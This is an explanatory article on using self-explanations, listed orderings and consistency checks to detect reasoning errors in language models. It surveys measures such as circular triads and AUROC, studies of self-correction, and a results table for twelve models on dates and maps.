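# Using self-explanations and consistency checks to detect reasoning errors in large language models

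## Orderings, self-explanations and confidence in language models

Large language models sometimes contradict themselves, and researchers use the contradictions to find mistakes. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to compare rivers, mountains, cities and the like. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, gave the river Breg a length of 120 km and the river Krka a length of 76 km, but when asked in a separate prompt which is shorter, it answered the Breg. The comparison was correct and its length for the Breg was far too high, since the Breg is 49 km long and the Krka 73 km.

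Someone who has never heard of either river can tell from the answers that something is wrong, but not what. Trusting the lengths over the comparison would have discarded the correct answer. The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Before choosing the Breg, the model put the Krka at around 70 km and the Breg at "maybe around 30", then raised the possibility that it had swapped them. It had therefore produced two lengths for the same river, one four times the other.

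A pairwise claim is a statement about how two entities compare, such as "the Breg is shorter than the Krka". A listed ordering is the full ranking or timeline that a model writes out when asked, and it can be as short as two rivers with their lengths. A self-explanation is the model's own account of the facts or reasoning behind its answer.

### What an ordering commits a model to

Lengths and dates put entities in a total order if there are no ties. Of any two entities, exactly one comes before the other, and the relation is transitive, so if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C. A ranking of n entities therefore determines the order of all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 pairs for 20 historical events.

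A model that lists the 20 events in order answers all 190 pairwise questions at once. These answers cannot contradict one another, because a list that names each event once cannot contain a loop. If the model answers the questions one at a time, it may put A before B, B before C and C before A. At least one of the three claims in this circular triad must be false.

Transitivity also applies outside rankings. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) repeats an example from Macaw, an older question-answering model, which answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. Swapping the two names in a comparison should not change the answer, but it often does because models show position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its position in the prompt. Lehmann and colleagues gave their models every pair in both orders,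 which reveals the bias.

A model's claims are logically consistent if they don't contradict each other, but they can still be false. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) imagine a model whose outputs place every country at the North Pole and give each an area of one square metre. These outputs are false, but they are consistent with each other.

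### Tokens, probabilities and samples

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then draws a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Sampling means drawing several complete answers to the same prompt in this way.

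A setting called the temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. With logits $z_i$ and temperature $\tau$, token $i$ has probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, "Krka" with logit 2 and "Breg" with logit 1. It picks "Krka" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Temperature changes the gap between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the most likely token. When researchers count contradictions, a high temperature may make a model look less consistent than it is, because the model produces unlikely tokens more often, as Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Consistency in Language Models*.

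The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products quickly become tiny, so software reports log-probabilities (usually called "logprobs"), which are added instead of multiplied. A probability of 0.9 has a natural logarithm of about −0.11 and a probability of 0.5 about −0.69, so numbers nearer zero mean more confidence. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36, or a log-probability of −1.02. Longer answers get lower probabilities just because they have more tokens. To offset this, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of taking the root that matches the number of tokens. For the three-token answer, the cube root of 0.36 is 0.71.

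Scores of this kind are token-level confidences, and developers already use them. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide for programmers, shows how to convert a log-probability into a probability and accept a classification only above a threshold such as 90%, or send it to a person when the top two options are close. OpenAI's *using logprobs* describes a similar use. However, log-probabilities are not always available. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quoted the error that several GPT-5 models returned: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

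Token probabilities also measure how likely a particular wording is, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Lamb and colleagues give the example of a question about a Shakespeare play, where "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" are the same answer. Some methods, such as semantic entropy, therefore group sampled answers by meaning before measuring the model's uncertainty.

Alternatively, researchers can ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, which is called verbal confidence. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate systems that report their uncertainty, uses prompts for both kinds of confidence. For token-level confidence, the model must answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, and the researchers record that letter's probability. For verbal confidence, it must reply with a letter and a probability between 0 and 1. A further prompt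 combines the two approaches by showing the model a proposed answer and asking whether it is correct. The researchers then use the probability of the token "True" as the score. This score is still a token-level confidence, but in a judgement about the answer rather than in the answer itself.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models further to produce long chains of thought, largely by rewarding them for correct answers to problems, mostly mathematical, whose answers a program can check. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) allowed their reasoning models up to 60,000 tokens per answer, so every extra sample takes a lot of computation. A chain of thought can serve as a self-explanation, but it is faithful only if it describes what actually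 produced the answer.

### Two meanings of "self-consistency"

Novikova and colleagues reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency. The meaning of "self-consistency" is arguably even less settled, because two large bodies of work use the word for different things.

In one body of work, self-consistency means that a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Del and colleagues compute it as the share of samples that match the most common answer. If seven samples out of ten name the Krka as the longer river, the score is 0.7. With two samples, the score can only be 0.5 or 1, so the measure is coarse when there are few samples. Taking the most common answer as the final one is called majority voting. In the other body of work, which includes Lin and colleagues, self-consistency means that a model's claims about different things do not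 contradict each other.

A model can give the same answer each time it is asked a question without its answers forming a consistent order, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a model might place the Krka above the Breg, the Breg above a third river, and the third river above the Krka, each in ten samples out of ten. These answers are stable, but they form a loop. If the model instead splits six to four on every pair, its majority answers may still form a perfect order.

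From here on, sample agreement means how often a model gives the same answer to the same question, and logical consistency means freedom from contradiction. A repeated error is a wrong answer that a model gives on every sample. The literature calls this a "self-consistent error", a term that makes it easy to confuse sample agreement with logical consistency. Sample agreement cannot reveal a repeated error because every sample gives the same answer.

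*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) uses "self-consistency" differently, to mean that a model's later judgement matches its own earlier output. In one of its tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct. When given the rewritten question, it should pick that option. Novikova and colleagues use the term in one place for the stability of explanations across similar inputs, and in another for agreement between a model's reasoning and its final answer.

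### How good is a confidence score?

Sample agreement, token-level confidence and verbal confidence all give each answer a score. Researchers usually compare these measures by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

If three correct answers have scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.90 and 0.40, there are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer scores higher in four of these pairs, since 0.80 and 0.60 are both below 0.90. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, with ties counted as half, so here it is 4/6, or about 0.67. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many papers multiply the AUROC by 100. Some also treat errors as the cases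 to detect, and measure how often wrong answers score higher than correct ones on some measure of doubt.

AUROC depends only on how confidence scores rank the answers. If a model halved every confidence it reported, its AUROC would not change, but a stated 40% would now mean what 80% meant before. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is correct, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Lamb and colleagues point out that a score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Del and colleagues chose AUROC partly because models' self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale.

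### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

Checking its own work can mean at least three things for a model: detecting an error (recognising that an answer or a piece of reasoning contains one), locating it (pointing to the step where it occurs), or correcting it (producing the right version).

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) includes an example that shows the difference between detecting, locating and correcting an error. A model had to put the words hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone and credulity in alphabetical order. In its fourth step it wrote credulity, phone, ponderosa, leaving out hypochlorite, but in its fifth it gave all four words in the correct order. Detecting the error means reporting that the reasoning has a flaw, locating it means identifying step four, and correcting it means putting hypochlorite back. Because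 the final answer is correct, a study that scores only final answers would count this case as a success.

A model that is better at recognising its errors is not necessarily better at correcting them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 of the harder problems from a set of grade-school mathematics questions and then tested them on their own wrong solutions. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 27% when asked to check and correct them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and repaired 29%. A model can repair more errors than it recognises because it may solve the problem again and get the right answer. These models are old, and the detection figures cover only wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would score 100%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 82% may therefore reflect a tendency to call solutions wrong more than an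 ability to tell wrong solutions from right ones.

Li also asked the models to locate the faulty step and try again with that location as a hint. The hint lowered GPT-3.5's repair rate from 27% to 15% and Claude's from 29% to 13%. It raised DeepSeek-Chat's repairs from 5 to 8 out of 30, although Li's abstract reports that it harmed all three models. The hint helped when Tyen and colleagues supplied the true location instead of the model's own guess, so locating an error badly can make a model worse at correcting it.

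Many studies measure only part of the chain of detecting, locating and correcting an error. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) plants a known false claim and tests whether changing the role label on that claim gets the model to correct it, so the existence and location of the error are already given. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, study locating separately. In one of their tests, an outside source has already established that the reasoning is wrong, so the model does not need to detect the error. In another, the model works alone, so the results of the two tests measure different things.

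Contradictions between a model's answers can be used to detect errors. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the general method, which is to ask questions whose true answers must obey some rule and check whether the model's answers obey it. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. When the rule is strict, every violation is a real error, but many errors violate no rule.

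### Three positions

Those who treat contradictions as a sign of error argue that the method can be used without an answer key, because checking whether two claims contradict each other doesn't require knowing whether either is true. They add that a model can assign high probability to each of two incompatible claims, so having it write out an ordering or an explanation may expose an error that the probabilities did not reveal.

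Those who rely on token probabilities hold that the probabilities a model computes as it writes already contain signs of failure. *How Language Models Fail* (2026), for example, looks for these signs in the spread of probability over possible next tokens, the gap between the top two, and the log-probability of the top one. On this view, a second round of questions is worthwhile only if it catches errors that these measures can't detect.

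Sceptics doubt that a model can check itself without outside help. The same model produces both the answer and the check, so one gap in its knowledge can lead to a wrong answer, a coherent explanation supporting it and a check that finds no error. Sceptics would rather rely on a calculator, a database, a separately trained checker or a person.

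## How a listed ordering is checked against earlier claims

Suppose a model has answered questions about which of 20 historical figures were born earlier, and someone wants to know which answers to distrust. The check has five steps:

1. Collect the pairwise claims, one pair per prompt, asking about each pair in both orders.
2. Ask the model to list all 20 figures from the earliest birth to the latest.
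3. Read the order of every pair off the list and compare it with the claim about that pair.
4. Flag each pair on which the claim and the list differ.
5. Decide which of the two to believe.

Asking about each pair in both orders guards against position bias, which can create a contradiction or hide one. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether models' choices between moral violations fit a single ranking of moral principles. With one set of situations, Llama 4's choices formed a perfect ranking in the original order but a loop when the researchers swapped the two situations in each pair.

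Steps 3 and 4 are mechanical, so a short program can do them. It should first confirm that each name appears in the list exactly once. Leaving the comparison to the model is riskier. Lin and colleagues gave models sets of contradictory statements about places on an invented map and asked them to either work out how two places were related or report the contradiction. GPT-4o reported it in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and OpenAI's o4-mini in 99%. Every set contained a contradiction, so the test didn't measure how often a model would report one that wasn't there.

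### The same conversation or a fresh one

If the person asks for the list in the same conversation, the earlier claims are part of the model's input, and the model can build the list to fit them. The list will then agree with the claims even where they are wrong. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that errors spread from one answer to the next. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a data-mapping technique, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model carried over a setting from its old code that didn't belong, which introduced a bug, but it wrote a correct program when the old code was left out of the conversation. The study covered four models, including GPT-5.2.

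Since at least 2023, researchers have separated the check from the answer to reduce errors. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), a model drafts an answer, writes questions to test the draft's facts, answers those questions and then revises the draft. The method worked better when the model answered the questions without seeing the draft. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses the same separation in training examples, where the model answers a reworded question without seeing its first answer.

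But a fresh conversation only removes errors that spread through the transcript. If the model has learned the wrong birth date, it will probably use that date in both conversations. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that starting a new chat corrected none of the 81 trivia answers that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong when asked a second time.

The benefit for reviewing longer work is also uncertain. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the 1.5-point difference between that and the fresh session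 could easily be due to chance.

Keeping the conversation history can help a model fix a fault that has already been found. *A-ProS* (2026) describes a system that writes programs for competition problems and revises them after outside feedback. It solved 40.4% of 47 problems when it kept the history and 29.8% when it cleared the history before each retry, a difference of five problems. A fresh conversation seems safer when the model has to find the fault itself, because a model that can see its earlier claims may copy the list from them, and a copied list can't reveal a conflict with those claims.

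### Five entities and ten claims

Suppose a model compares every pair among five rivers whose true order, longest first, is A, B, C, D, E. It gets nine of the ten comparisons right but ranks E above A. Because it also ranks A above B and B above E, these three claims form a loop. The same happens with C or D in place of B, so one wrong claim creates three circular triads, and the contradiction is visible before anyone asks the model for a list. Reversing the claim about A and E is the only single change that removes all three loops, so in this case a checker can identify the mistake from the claims alone.

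Now suppose the model gets A and E right but puts D above C. The ten claims fit the ordering A, B, D, C, E, so they contain no loop. If the model then lists the rivers correctly, the list contradicts its claim about C and D, and the program flags that pair. If the list has the same swap, it agrees with all ten claims, and the program can't detect the error from the model's answers.

A single reversed claim creates one circular triad for each entity that lies between the two in the true order. Checking for loops therefore catches a mistake about the longest and shortest river but misses one about neighbours, which are presumably the pairs a model finds hardest. When exactly one entity lies between the two, the check finds a loop but can't identify the wrong claim. If the true order is A, B, C and the model puts C above A, reversing any one of the three claims about them removes the loop, but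 only one of those repairs gives the true order. A list can break the tie between the three repairs.

### Two measures of inconsistency

Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, introduced a way to score a judge by counting circular triads. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply it to language models. Let $n$ be the number of entities and $s_i$ the number of claims that put entity $i$ above another. The number of circular triads is

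$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2}.$$

The first term counts all sets of three entities. In a set without a loop, exactly one entity is above both of the others, so the second term counts the sets without loops. The largest possible number of circular triads is

$$T_{\max} = \begin{cases} n(n^2-1)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is odd,} \\ n(n^2-4)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is even,} \end{cases}$$

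and the coefficient of consistency is

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}.$$

The coefficient is 1 when there are no loops and 0 when there are as many as possible. With A and E reversed, the five rivers are ranked higher in 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. The second term is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, so the number of loops is $T$ = 10 − 7 = 3. Five entities can form at most 5 loops, so the coefficient is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. With C and D reversed instead, there are no loops and the coefficient is 1, although the model has made the same number of mistakes.

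A model that gets nine out of ten claims right can have a coefficient of only 0.4. The coefficient is hard to interpret on short lists. Answering every question by coin toss would put an average of a quarter of all triples in a loop, which gives an average coefficient of 0.5 for five entities and about 0.14 for 20. This average approaches 0 as lists get longer. These figures do not show whether a high coefficient goes with accurate answers.

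The other common measure is the share of claims that would have to be reversed to remove every loop. If $R(\pi)$ is the number of claims that contradict an ordering $\pi$, the share is

$$f = \frac{\min_\pi R(\pi)}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

This share is 1/10 for the A and E reversal and 0 for the C and D reversal. It is closer to an intuitive error count but harder to compute. Twenty entities have about 2.4 quintillion possible orderings, and nobody knows a method that always finds the best one quickly for long lists. Researchers therefore use approximations, which can make the share too high but never too low.

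Both formulas assume a claim about every pair, and fifty entities have 1,225 pairs. Pokharel and colleagues show that the coefficient can be estimated from a random selection of pairs, using only triples for which all three claims are available. Asking about half the pairs completes about one triple in eight, which for 20 entities leaves some 140 triples. When every pair has a claim, any longer loop contains a loop of three, but when claims are missing, a loop of four can exist without one, and a count of triples will miss it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, avoid this by drawing random subsets of a chosen size and reporting the share that contain no loop of any length.

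### How often the check succeeds

How well a list exposes wrong claims depends on how often the claim and the list are wrong together. In a hypothetical example, 20% of the pairwise claims are wrong, and the list puts 10% of pairs in the wrong order.

Each question has only two possible answers, so when the claim and the list are both wrong, they agree and the program doesn't flag the pair. It flags a pair only when exactly one of them is wrong. With error rates of 20% for claims and 10% for the list, and if the errors are independent, only the claim is wrong on 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs, and only the list is wrong on 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. The program therefore catches 18 of every 20 wrong claims (90%), and the claim is wrong in 18 of every 26 flagged pairs (69%).

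If a model relies on the same faulty memory for both the claim and the list, its errors won't be independent. If both are wrong on 8% of pairs, instead of the 2% that independence implies, then the claim alone is wrong on 12% and the list alone on 2%. The check then catches 60% of wrong claims, and 86% of the claims it flags are wrong. The two cases compare as follows for 1,000 pairs.

| Illustrative figures for 1,000 pairs | Independent errors | Both wrong on 8% of pairs |
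|---|---|---|
| Pairs flagged | 260 | 140 |
| Wrong claims caught, out of 200 | 180 (90%) | 120 (60%) |
| Flags that point to a wrong claim | 69% | 86% |
| Wrong claims among unflagged pairs | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 80 of 860 (9.3%) |

In general, if claims are wrong at rate $p$, listed pairs at rate $q$ and both together at rate $b$, then

$$\text{share caught} = \frac{p-b}{p}, \qquad \text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{p-b}{p+q-2b}.$$

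Shared errors make the check look better than it is. The program raises fewer flags, and a larger share of them are right, but it misses four times as many wrong claims. A low rate of contradictions can therefore mean either that the model is usually right or that it makes the same mistakes twice. Which of the two columns is closer to practice depends on how often models repeat an error.

A flag can also come from an error in the list rather than in the claim. If the list were wrong on 30% of pairs and the errors were independent, only 37% of flags would mark wrong claims.

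### Which side to believe

Disagreements between the list and the earlier claims are more useful for choosing which pairs to look up than for replacing the claims with the list's answers. Always using the list's answer would leave the list's own error rate, which is 10% in the illustration. Looking up every flagged pair would leave 20 wrong answers in 1,000 if the errors were independent (260 lookups), and 80 if they were shared (140 lookups).

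Researchers disagree about which format to trust more when looking things up isn't possible. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rank products and services from web extracts, once as a whole list and once by comparing every pair. They treated the pairwise result as the better guide to the true order. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. It was 0.911 for well-known entities such as popular cars and 0.556 for obscure ones such as Toronto law firms, so the two rankings disagreed on about 4% of pairs in the familiar case and 22% in the obscure one. The study had no answer key, so it can't show which ranking was better.

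*Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) also favours pairwise comparison, because it is more stable. When five features of a dataset were ranked 20 times, the average τ between runs was 0.85 for rankings built from pairs and 0.62 for direct lists. The gap was smaller for seven features of another dataset, at 0.77 against 0.69. *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026) prefers lists, partly because a model's pairwise choices between candidate trivia answers contained many contradictions. This is weaker support for lists than it seems, because even a wrong list has no loops. The stability of pairwise rankings doesn't show that they are correct either.

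Lehmann and colleagues found that when models compare two entities, they often fail to use numbers they have learned. This is a stronger reason to prefer a list, at least one with dates or lengths.

The pattern of contradictions sometimes helps locate the error. If the model claims that E is above A, that claim forms three loops with its other claims, and a correct list also contradicts it. If it claims that D is above C, only the list contradicts it, so the check can't show which of the two is wrong. Flags can also cluster around one entity. If the list reads B, C, D, E, A but the claims all put A on top, all four flags involve A. The model has clearly made a mistake about A, though it could be in either the list or the claims. The person checking then needs to look up one river instead of four pairs.

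### Twelve models on dates, maps and a family tree

Lin and colleagues measured contradictions between factual comparisons most systematically. Their program found the ordering that best fit a model's claims and counted the claims that contradicted that ordering, without asking the model for a list, so their method would catch the reversal of A and E but miss the one between C and D.

The models compared the dates of 20 artworks from the 2000s (such as novels and films), 20 older historical figures and 20 recent ones. They also said whether one US city or state lay north-east, north-west, south-east or south-west of another, with 20 cities and 51 states. The researchers split each of these location answers into an east–west claim and a north–south claim. The models also answered questions about two invented worlds, a map of 20 points and a family tree of 11 people over four generations, using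 facts supplied in the prompt. Each prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

The table gives scores in per cent, and lower is better. Where there are two numbers, they are for east–west and north–south, in that order. The family-tree column is an error rate, because the ten relations in the prompt determine every answer.

| Model | Artworks | Older figures | Recent figures | US cities | US states | Family tree |
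|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0 / 1.1 | 0.4 / 0.9 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 0 / 0 | 0.9 / 1.9 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4 | 18.5 | 4.2 | 0 / 1.1 | 0.4 / 0.9 | 10.8 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.5 / 1.1 | 0.7 / 1.8 | 2.0 |
| o1-mini | 21.9 | 36.8 | 14.5 | 4.7 / 3.7 | 2.3 / 2.7 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2 | 57.1 | 63.0 | 74.8 / 75.1 | 79.5 / 79.0 | 8.8 |
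| Qwen3-30B | 60.0 | 67.4 | 64.2 | 62.6 / 63.7 | 68.6 / 70.6 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 82.2 / 25.5 | 88.2 / 24.0 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.2 | 56.1 | 50.1 | 83.9 / 17.9 | 73.8 / 20.7 | 71.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.8 | 55.8 | 32.1 | 37.7 / 23.2 | 35.4 / 28.7 | 33.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.7 | 61.1 | 49.6 | 62.6 / 43.5 | 58.4 / 35.7 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 56.4 | 83.7 | 64.4 | 82.4 / 59.4 | 89.7 / 68.5 | 84.3 |

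The scores for dates and US places make the models look less consistent than they are. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, which gives 380 answers for 20 entities, but divided the number of contradictory answers by 190. GPT-4o's 13.7% on older figures therefore means that 26 of its 380 answers, or about 7%, contradicted the best ordering the program found. A model that always answered "before" would score 100%, so the measure mixes loops with position bias. When the researchers read the responses, they found that a preference for one answer was among the causes of the contradictions. The models also used different dates for the same event in different prompts, or analysed the two entities in reverse order and failed to reverse the answer. Many made mistakes with negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°, which helps to explain why Llama-3-8B scored so much worse on east–west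 than on north–south.

Qwen3-235B is one of the largest models in the table and did well on the family tree, but its scores on the US map were far worse than GPT-4o's, so size alone doesn't explain the results. Results on the invented map depended heavily on how the prompt supplied the facts. GPT-4o made no errors when it had the coordinates of every point, but its error rate was over 70% when it had only the position of each point relative to the previous one. With the same kind of prompt, the error rate was 26–27% for DeepSeek-R1 and at most about 3% for o4-mini.

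Lin and colleagues tried two repairs. The graph-based repair treats each claim as an arrow from one entity to another. It finds the groups of entities that loops tie together, ranks the members of each group by how many arrows point at them and reverses the arrows that contradict the ranking. The energy-based repair works from the other end. It gives every entity a position $x_i$ on a line, which guarantees a consistent order from the start, and then moves the positions to fit the claims. A claim that $i$ comes before $j$ adds a penalty of

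$$E_{ij} = \max(0,\ 1 + x_i - x_j),$$

which is zero only if $j$ lies at least one unit beyond $i$. The program shifts all positions step by step to reduce the total penalty.

The inconsistency scores from the two methods were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.98), which suggests that the approximations are sound. However, the energy-based method gave DeepSeek-V2-16B scores as high as 112%. A score above 100% means that reversing the fitted order would have contradicted fewer claims, so the method had not found the best order in those cases.

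Either repair removes every loop, but the accuracy of the result depends on the original claims. When the researchers took the true positions of the states and reversed a few relations at random, the energy-based method recovered nearly the whole order. The US map rebuilt from GPT-4o's repaired claims was close to the real one, with states slightly out of place. The map from Qwen2-7B's claims was equally consistent but nearly random. A little outside information helped the better models a lot. To make GPT-4o's map fully correct, the researchers had to supply the true order of 14 of 1,275 pairs from east to west and 22 from north to south.

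They also trained two small models on the correct dates and coordinates. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on artwork dates rose from 15% to 80%, but its inconsistency changed by no more than about three points on any dataset. Qwen2-7B learned less, and its inconsistency rose by 9 to 23 points. Learning the dates evidently wasn't enough to make the models compare them correctly.

### Newer measurements

All twelve models are now old. The newest, including o4-mini and the two Qwen3 models, date from spring 2025, while GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B date from 2024. The results show that models from that period contradicted themselves on simple facts, but they are weak evidence of how often current models do.

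Most measurements on somewhat newer models concern matters of judgement, where there may be no true order. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), models chose the better of two long answers to a question. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three models, had the lowest rate of three-way loops (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) at 4.7%, compared with 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

The wording of the question can matter more than the choice of model. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used 50 phrasings to ask models which of two numbers, baby names or invented cities they preferred. When they took the majority answer across phrasings, removing all loops would have meant reversing 17% of the choices between numbers, 9% between cities and 7% between names. They divided by all answers, so these figures should be doubled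 to compare them with those of Lin and colleagues. For numbers, asking which one the model "would put first" lowered the share to 0.2%, perhaps because models then sorted the numbers by size. Asking which one it would "personally fancy" raised the share to a third. Anyone who collects pairwise claims should keep the wording fixed, though wording probably affects answers to factual questions less.

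An average also doesn't show which documents have the loops. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the model, between a third and a half of the documents had at least one loop. On the worst document, Mistral Small's choices put 17 of the 56 triples (30.4%) in a loop, more than the average of 14 expected from coin tosses. Reversing the fewest choices needed to remove the loops barely improved the overall rankings, because most documents had almost nothing to repair. The paper recommends using loops to find the documents on which a judge is unreliable. The method in Huang, Sun and Yang's *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) rewords each prompt several times, discards comparisons that form inconsistent patterns, and ranks on the rest.

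Asking a model to reason before it answers doesn't reliably make its orderings more consistent. Liu and colleagues had models put events in order and checked random sets of five events for loops. DeepSeek-chat-v2 was free of loops in 93.8% of sets when it answered directly and in 81.6% when it reasoned first. They suspect that reasoning led the model to apply slightly different standards to each pair. The models they tested predate those trained specifically to reason, so the finding may not apply to the newer ones.

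Pokharel and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models on decisions about who should get housing support or emergency care first. Llama always had the highest coefficient of consistency, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. A practitioner who checked only for loops would have picked Llama, even though its rankings varied more between runs than Qwen's.

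## The case that contradictions expose knowledge the model did not use

Language models can usually convert 5.7 × 10² to 570 and tell that 580 is larger than 570, yet some of them answer that 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. The first two answers contradict the third, so comparing all three exposes the mistake. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of numbers like these. The models chose the larger number only 50–70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and two of them almost always named the second number. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 94% of the time.

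The smaller models had nevertheless computed the right answer. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and it identified the larger number in 93–99% of pairs. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not why the model failed to use it.

The best argument for treating contradictions as a sign of error is that a model often has the facts it needs but answers by a shortcut, such as naming whichever option came second. A question about a single fact has no options to choose between, so the shortcut doesn't apply. Asking for the facts separately should therefore expose the mistake, provided the model states them more accurately than it answers the original question.

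### Ten attributes and twelve prompts

Lehmann and colleagues tested this with ten numerical attributes from Wikidata, a public database: atomic numbers, building heights, mountain heights, city populations, country populations, river lengths, stadium capacities, university enrolments, the heat of chilli peppers and people's social media followings. For each attribute, they took up to 1,000 of the most viewed entities and paired each with one random entity from the lower half of the values and one from the upper half. Few of these pairs are likely to appear together anywhere on the web, so a model can't simply have memorised the comparisons.

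The researchers used 12 prompts for each pair, asking for the larger entity in three wordings and the smaller in three, each with the names in both orders. In separate prompts, they asked for each entity's value in three wordings and kept the answer with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one whose tokens the model found most probable. They therefore used token-level confidence to choose the numbers, although their results are the main support for the rival approach.

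They computed three measures on the same set of comparisons:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of direct comparisons that are correct.
- Numerical accuracy is the share of comparisons that come out right if the model's separate numbers decide them.
- Internal consistency is the share of direct comparisons that agree with those numbers.

For the Breg and the Krka, the direct comparison was correct, the numbers gave the wrong order, and the two were inconsistent.

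Across ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, numerical accuracy was consistently much higher than pairwise accuracy. The smallest models were barely better than chance at direct comparisons. Pairwise accuracy rose with model size, but numerical accuracy didn't always. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but were worse at comparing entities. The larger models' advantage therefore came at least partly from making better use of their numerical knowledge.

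These results also show that the comparison was wrong in more than half of the contradictions, because comparisons were wrong more often than the numbers. For example, suppose a model gets 30% of comparisons and 20% of numerical orders wrong, and gets both wrong on 10% of pairs. Then only the comparison is wrong on 20% of pairs and only the numerical order on 10%, so the comparison is wrong in two out of three contradictions.

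When a response contained several numbers, such as a population and the year of the estimate, the program kept the one closest to the true value, which made the results look better than they were. Someone checking a model without an answer key couldn't make that choice. The effect is probably small, because the researchers had told the models to answer as briefly as possible.

### Popularity, order and co-occurrence

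The researchers looked for three shortcuts that could explain the wrong comparisons. A model might choose the more popular entity, measured by page views, or favour the first or second name in the prompt. It might also choose a name that tends to appear near words such as "longest" or "tallest". They estimated this co-occurrence with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on the contexts they appear in. They measured how much closer each name was to five adjectives for large values than to five for small ones.

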